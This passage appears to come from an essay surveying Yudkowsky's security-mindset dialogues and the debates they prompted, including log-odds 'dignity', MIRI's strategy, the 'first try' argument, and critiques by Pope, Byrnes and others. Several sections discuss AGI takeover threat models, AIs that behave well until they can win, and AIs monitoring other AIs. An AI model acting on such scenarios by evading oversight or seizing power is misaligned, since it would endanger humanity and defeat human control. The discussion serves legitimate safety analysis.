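Yudkowsky returned to the curve on 1 April 2022, in a LessWrong post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. By then he thought humanity was about as likely to survive artificial general intelligence as Topaz was to build secure drones. He wrote that people struggle to stay motivated when prospects are in "the basement of the logistic success curve", because doubling the chance of survival only takes it from 0% to 0%. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the change in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, a MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes.

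Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked measuring progress in log odds of survival. He imagined a research success that cut his own estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes roughly double the odds of survival, from 4:1 to 9:1 for Christiano and from 1:99 to 1:49 for Yudkowsky, even though the first halves the risk and the second barely changes it. Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark, where finding one digit provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

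However, maximizing expected log odds of survival can lead to the wrong choice. A commenter compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a 50/50 gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants to survive should take it. But its average log odds correspond to a probability of only about 0.32%, so someone maximizing expected log odds would refuse. The answer also depends on whether they calculate before or after learning the gamble's result. They might even avoid learning useful facts about the danger, because learning them would spread out the possible odds and lower their expected logarithm. The commenter argued that this goal violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk.

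Yudkowsky replied that one should aim for absolute probability in the long run and use log odds as a guide in the short run. He compared this to betting only a fraction of one's bankroll. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling all his money and a 49% chance of losing it all gains on average by accepting the bet. But if he accepts ten such bets in a row, he has about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. Someone who expects many more chances to bet should therefore protect the bankroll, and someone with a very low probability of success should likewise keep taking steps that multiply the odds. He added that this holds only while one expects more such opportunities and does not expect a chance to gain a large amount of probability at once.

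The commenter also objected that anyone who expects a long run of improvements should already believe the odds are better than they look. Someone confident of twenty doublings, for example, cannot also think the final chance is one in a million. The reply therefore supports using log odds as a rule of thumb for someone unsure what will come next, but not as a statement of what to want. The commenter accepted this, and compared it to training a game-playing program by rewarding it for each level cleared, although the aim is to finish the game.

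### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal of raising the log odds but objected to the slogan "dying with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that the phrase usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, which he did not find inspiring. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a different frame of mind.

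Several readers doubted that it would stay identical in practice. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, so someone who plays to the outs he can think of may wreck others he never noticed. Readers also worried that the phrase encourages Amber's mistake of choosing a comfortable improbability and then acting as if it were true. One added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people drawn to desperate schemes could outweigh many drawn to good ones.

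Ladish warned against assuming that a favourite scheme will work. He said he knew of no outs, and that for now playing to one's outs might mostly mean looking for them. He worried more that people would stop trying to make plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

The best defence of Yudkowsky's use of "dignity" came from a reader who treated it as a way to compare plans. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't use that number to rank them, but they may still be able to tell that one plan is more dignified than another. This is plausible, but it depends on people's sense of dignity tracking the odds of survival and not just what looks admirable.

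### Whether the later post reverses Coral's advice

Coral tells Amber to give up on what can't be salvaged, while Yudkowsky tells his readers to keep working at odds he considers about as bad. These two pieces of advice would contradict each other if a bit of log odds were valuable in itself. A fivefold gain for Topaz would then be worth as much as a fivefold gain for a project with a 15% chance of success, and Coral would have no reason to prefer the second.

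They are compatible if log odds are only a way to measure progress within a single undertaking. Amber can leave Topaz and help someone else, but people who want humanity to survive have no other humanity to help. They have to weigh the tiny gain against other ways of improving the same odds, or against rest. Yudkowsky applied this to himself, writing that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely and the curve was steep, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

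MIRI has since made a choice of the same kind. In 2023, the release of ChatGPT was making governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI took this as "a glimmer of hope" and changed its strategy. By 2024, it was putting policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Its new aim was to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide, which it expected to be difficult but considered "the most viable path".

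## The application to artificial general intelligence

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogues partly with artificial general intelligence in mind. He interrupts the first to discuss it in his own voice, and near the end of the second, Coral extends her argument well beyond drones. He also wrote a direct version that month, about real laboratories, but did not publish it until 2022.

### What the dialogues say about AGI

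In MIRI's first dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to measure the rate at which an AI system improves itself. He worried that the system might make a breakthrough overnight and do a great deal of thinking while nobody was watching. The other person thought an AGI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that "you've written the wrong code" if the system will hurt you when a certain speed of improvement turns out to be possible.

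Yudkowsky would have an AGI measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer has checked its progress. That would work even if the improvement took a millisecond, whereas relying on a person with a stop button is safe only if disaster is slower than human reactions. For the same reason, he would let an AGI use only methods that an operator has approved. If operators instead list forbidden methods, somebody has to notice each new method and forbid it in time.

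As in the donotreply.com case, the designer stops relying on a doubtful belief, in this case about speed. But the new design still assumes that the system measures its improvement correctly and that the operator understands what she is approving. Yudkowsky grants that some other mistake might stop the system from working as intended, but he prefers that problem to a system that hurts people even when it works.

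He then makes the more ambitious demand that the designer should make sure the AGI never searches for ways to hurt people. Blocking each method it might find is like hiding seven keys in seven places. He argues that if an AGI would hurt people if it suddenly gained enormous power, it is already in some sense trying to hurt them and failing only because it lacks the ability.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to do this, but he sketches the safety story he would like to write. He would replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with the claim that training can only produce neural networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill the programmers. He admits that this still mentions the desired outcome too much. It is also much less specific than Coral's password story, which gave figures of 50 bits and a trillion guesses, because nobody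 knows what the properties are.

In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral suggests that her argument might hold for any complex system that must stay robust under strong optimization pressure, whether external or internal. Thieves would put external pressure on the drones. An AGI would also search for plans itself, so much of the pressure would be internal. Amber expects Topaz to find this too abstract, or to answer that he already tests the drones to make sure they don't crash or give out too much money.

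### From Topaz to a real laboratory

Yudkowsky leaves readers to draw the obvious parallel between the drone company and an AI laboratory. Topaz has made real technical advances. He dislikes media stories about armies of evil drones. He respects computer security but thinks it is a different problem from his. He worries that somebody else will build merchant drones first and misuse them. Coral says that fear of a rival is common and "utterly different" from fear of what one's own system might do.

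Amber's plan to fund a safer competitor also has a counterpart in AGI development. Coral warns her that if the investors choose another Topaz, they will only make the race harder for anyone careful. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Yudkowsky says something like this had already happened. By his account, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had been trying to build a large lead over other laboratories until Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, "started an openness fad and an arms race".

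Yudkowsky wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. He described several levels of performance on each of six dimensions but cared mainly about whether a project was adequate.

| Dimension | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the disks if it suddenly tries to release the AI to the public. |
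| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep discoveries secret, and people learn only what they need to know. |
| Strong operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. The AGI runs in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection, and all staff pass checks like those for a government security clearance. |
| Common good commitment | The leaders' long-run aim is something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Their first priority is not to destroy humanity. |
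| Alignment mindset | The technical lead has the full security mindset, a deep understanding of how an AGI thinks, and almost unlimited influence. The team aims for the least capable AGI that will do the job, writes down its assumptions in neutral language, and keeps checking them. |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else. |

In Yudkowsky's account, the project needs secrecy to protect its lead. He expected a period of at least a year in which the project had a powerful AGI but could not yet use it safely to stop others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with a copy of the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world themselves. Leaked ideas might be nearly as bad, since he thought they could let a rival build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

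Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer" because he knew of no instructions that would help a project weak in it to improve. Graham's Design Paradox applies here too, so a new project will lack the mindset by default, however worried its founders are. He thought neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had left "the basement on the logistic success curve" in this respect. He advised anyone who wanted to try anyway to start with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a machine learning researcher.

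Yudkowsky also wrote that success essentially required trusting either him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, though he would not rule out a project with Paul Christiano in technical command. He thought Christiano's plan was far too expensive but had assumptions that one could at least examine. If only people with security mindset can recognize it in others, an outsider has no good way to check Yudkowsky's short list. Secrecy makes this problem worse. Coral praises the custom in computer security of many people trying to break a new proposal, and a closed project has fewer people to do that.

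The people on the list had not produced a safety story for AGI either. In the comments on Yudkowsky's document, MIRI's Rob Bensinger quoted the institute's 2017 strategy, which required developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that a system was aligned. Bensinger added that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. This fits their view that the problem is very hard. It also means that there is no worked example for AGI of the deep security Yudkowsky found missing at the laboratories.

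### Getting it right the first time

Coral tells Amber early on that anyone building something so new should plan what to do after the first try fails. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if the first try at superintelligent AI failed, nobody would be left to carry out such a plan. They describe a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

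Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, deny that the gap is so sharp in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. They also cite OpenAI's models, which they say became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong, and fixed it.

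That record is good evidence that patching achieves something. According to LessWrong's reference page on the security mindset, someone who patches one weak point after another could keep finding flaws forever. A product can still become much safer along the way. But the record covers only failures that developers could see and survive, and the book is about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising dragons, which will roast their owners when fully grown even if they grow slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. A slow rise in power would help a great deal if weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones, and much less if they don't.

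### Whether machine learning is like computer security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5%, disputed the comparison with computer security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers move to the remaining 1%. But Pope argued that a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, since the training process won't adapt to defeat it. Attempts to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules come from users, not from ChatGPT itself. Pope added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

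One commenter suggested that Pope look into childproofing, while admitting that it has little to do with children's values. More importantly, the commenter argued that training searches for a program that scores well, and that the program it finds may be able to think about the safeguards. Pope agreed that the security mindset would suit anyone facing a misaligned AI, but insisted that the training process is not an enemy. They still disagreed about how often training will produce a misaligned AI. The commenter thought an aligned AI was a narrow target that most choices of data and objective would miss. Pope thought large pretrained models had already brought enormous progress in getting AI to do what its developers meant.

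Coral had partly anticipated Pope by saying that optimization causes the trouble, with or without an adversary. Training has no malice, but if the scoring has a loophole, training may well find it. Pope's 99% could mean that a method produces a trustworthy AI in 99 attempts out of 100, which would indeed be a great achievement. It could also mean that an AI behaves well in 99 situations out of 100. That is much less reassuring, because a hostile user, or the AI's own search for an effective plan, may lead to the one situation in which it behaves badly.

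Yudkowsky first replied to Pope that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He also thought it odd for Pope to answer an unscripted podcast when Yudkowsky had published more careful arguments. Another reader then responded to one of those arguments, in which Yudkowsky had written that evolution is the only known case of a training process instilling goals different from its own, since people don't simply try to maximize their descendants. The reader argued that every human childhood is another such case, because people don't simply pursue whatever their brain's reward system rewards.

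Other critics on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky had adopted computer security's pessimism without its discipline. Security professionals have a rude slogan, "POC || GTFO", which tells anyone reporting a vulnerability to show a proof of concept or go away. The people who announced Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, could demonstrate how to use it to steal passwords from another program, and one critic thought only such demonstrations had made Intel take it seriously. Without this rule, people can seem prophetic by listing everything that might go wrong, because the warnings that come to nothing are forgotten and a few others come true.

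Defenders answered that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats some crashes as security holes before anyone has exploited them. The critics replied that Mozilla can rely on thousands of earlier cases of similar crashes that proved exploitable, and that alignment researchers have no such history. Cryptography is a better counterexample. Researchers held a conference in 2006 on codes that could resist quantum computers, although the best demonstration of the threat at the time was a quantum computer that had factored 15.

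The slogan is a sound rule for someone who says that a particular failure will happen. For example, some researchers had predicted that a self-reinforcing pattern might take over a training process. According to one critic, the effect appeared in a toy experiment but vanished in a more realistic one, and far fewer people heard about the second result. Coral, however, is asking for a reason to believe that a system is safe, and the people who say it is should have to provide one. Her demand is reasonable even if nobody can yet show a disaster, but it does not justify great confidence that one will occur.

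Some security professionals accept the analogy. In a LessWrong post, elspood, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argued that alignment won't happen by accident, just as a system won't have a security feature unless somebody designs one in.

Another objection came from a reader who shared many of Yudkowsky's fears. He argued that the security mindset can't show that AGI is coming or that it would be dangerous, just as it can't show that hackers read minds. Those claims need other arguments, namely that people find it very hard to specify what they want, that many goals give an AI reasons to do harmful things along the way, and that an AI can understand human wishes without caring about them. Anyone persuaded by these arguments has good reason to adopt the security mindset. This seems right, and it explains why Coral's case against Topaz is easier to accept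 than Yudkowsky's case against the laboratories, since everybody already believes that thieves exist.

Christiano's *Security and AI Alignment* makes the more modest claim that some alignment problems may appear first as security problems, because an attacker can often exploit a misaligned system. Researchers in the two fields therefore have reason to work together. One can accept this without thinking that today's laboratories are nearly hopeless.

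### Ordinary engineering and the missing specification

Aircraft and bridges are also dangerous when they fail, and engineers have good methods for making them safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about extinction had made a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. The next year, he called for a written specification of AI behaviour, with hundreds of pages on particular applications and acceptable errors.

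Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared every test with those predictions, because a device may pass a test and still behave in ways the model did not predict.

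Byrnes argued that none of this is available for an AGI that founds and runs a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist until he and his employees invented it. A list of prohibitions would not help much either, because an AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long it is, while one that reliably obeys the spirit would need no rule beyond "Don't do bad things."

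A commenter pointed out that laboratories do write long specifications for their current models, and that these grow as the models improve. The commenter broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought his view strikes many people as wrong because they trust current trends like this one more than abstract arguments that the future will be different.

Byrnes accepts Achiam's standards and considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum. He thinks AGI will have to work the first time it can seize power irreversibly, just as the spacecraft sensor had to work the first time it encountered the Sun. A specification might have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how to write one. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time to do the work. Achiam and Byrnes therefore agree about the standard more than their argument suggests,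 but they disagree about whether anyone yet knows enough to meet it.

Another commenter hoped to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, suggesting that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, they could watch the rest. This is a sensible use of redundancy, but it has the same problem as Amber's seven keys. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so whatever corrupts one may also corrupt the AIs watching it.
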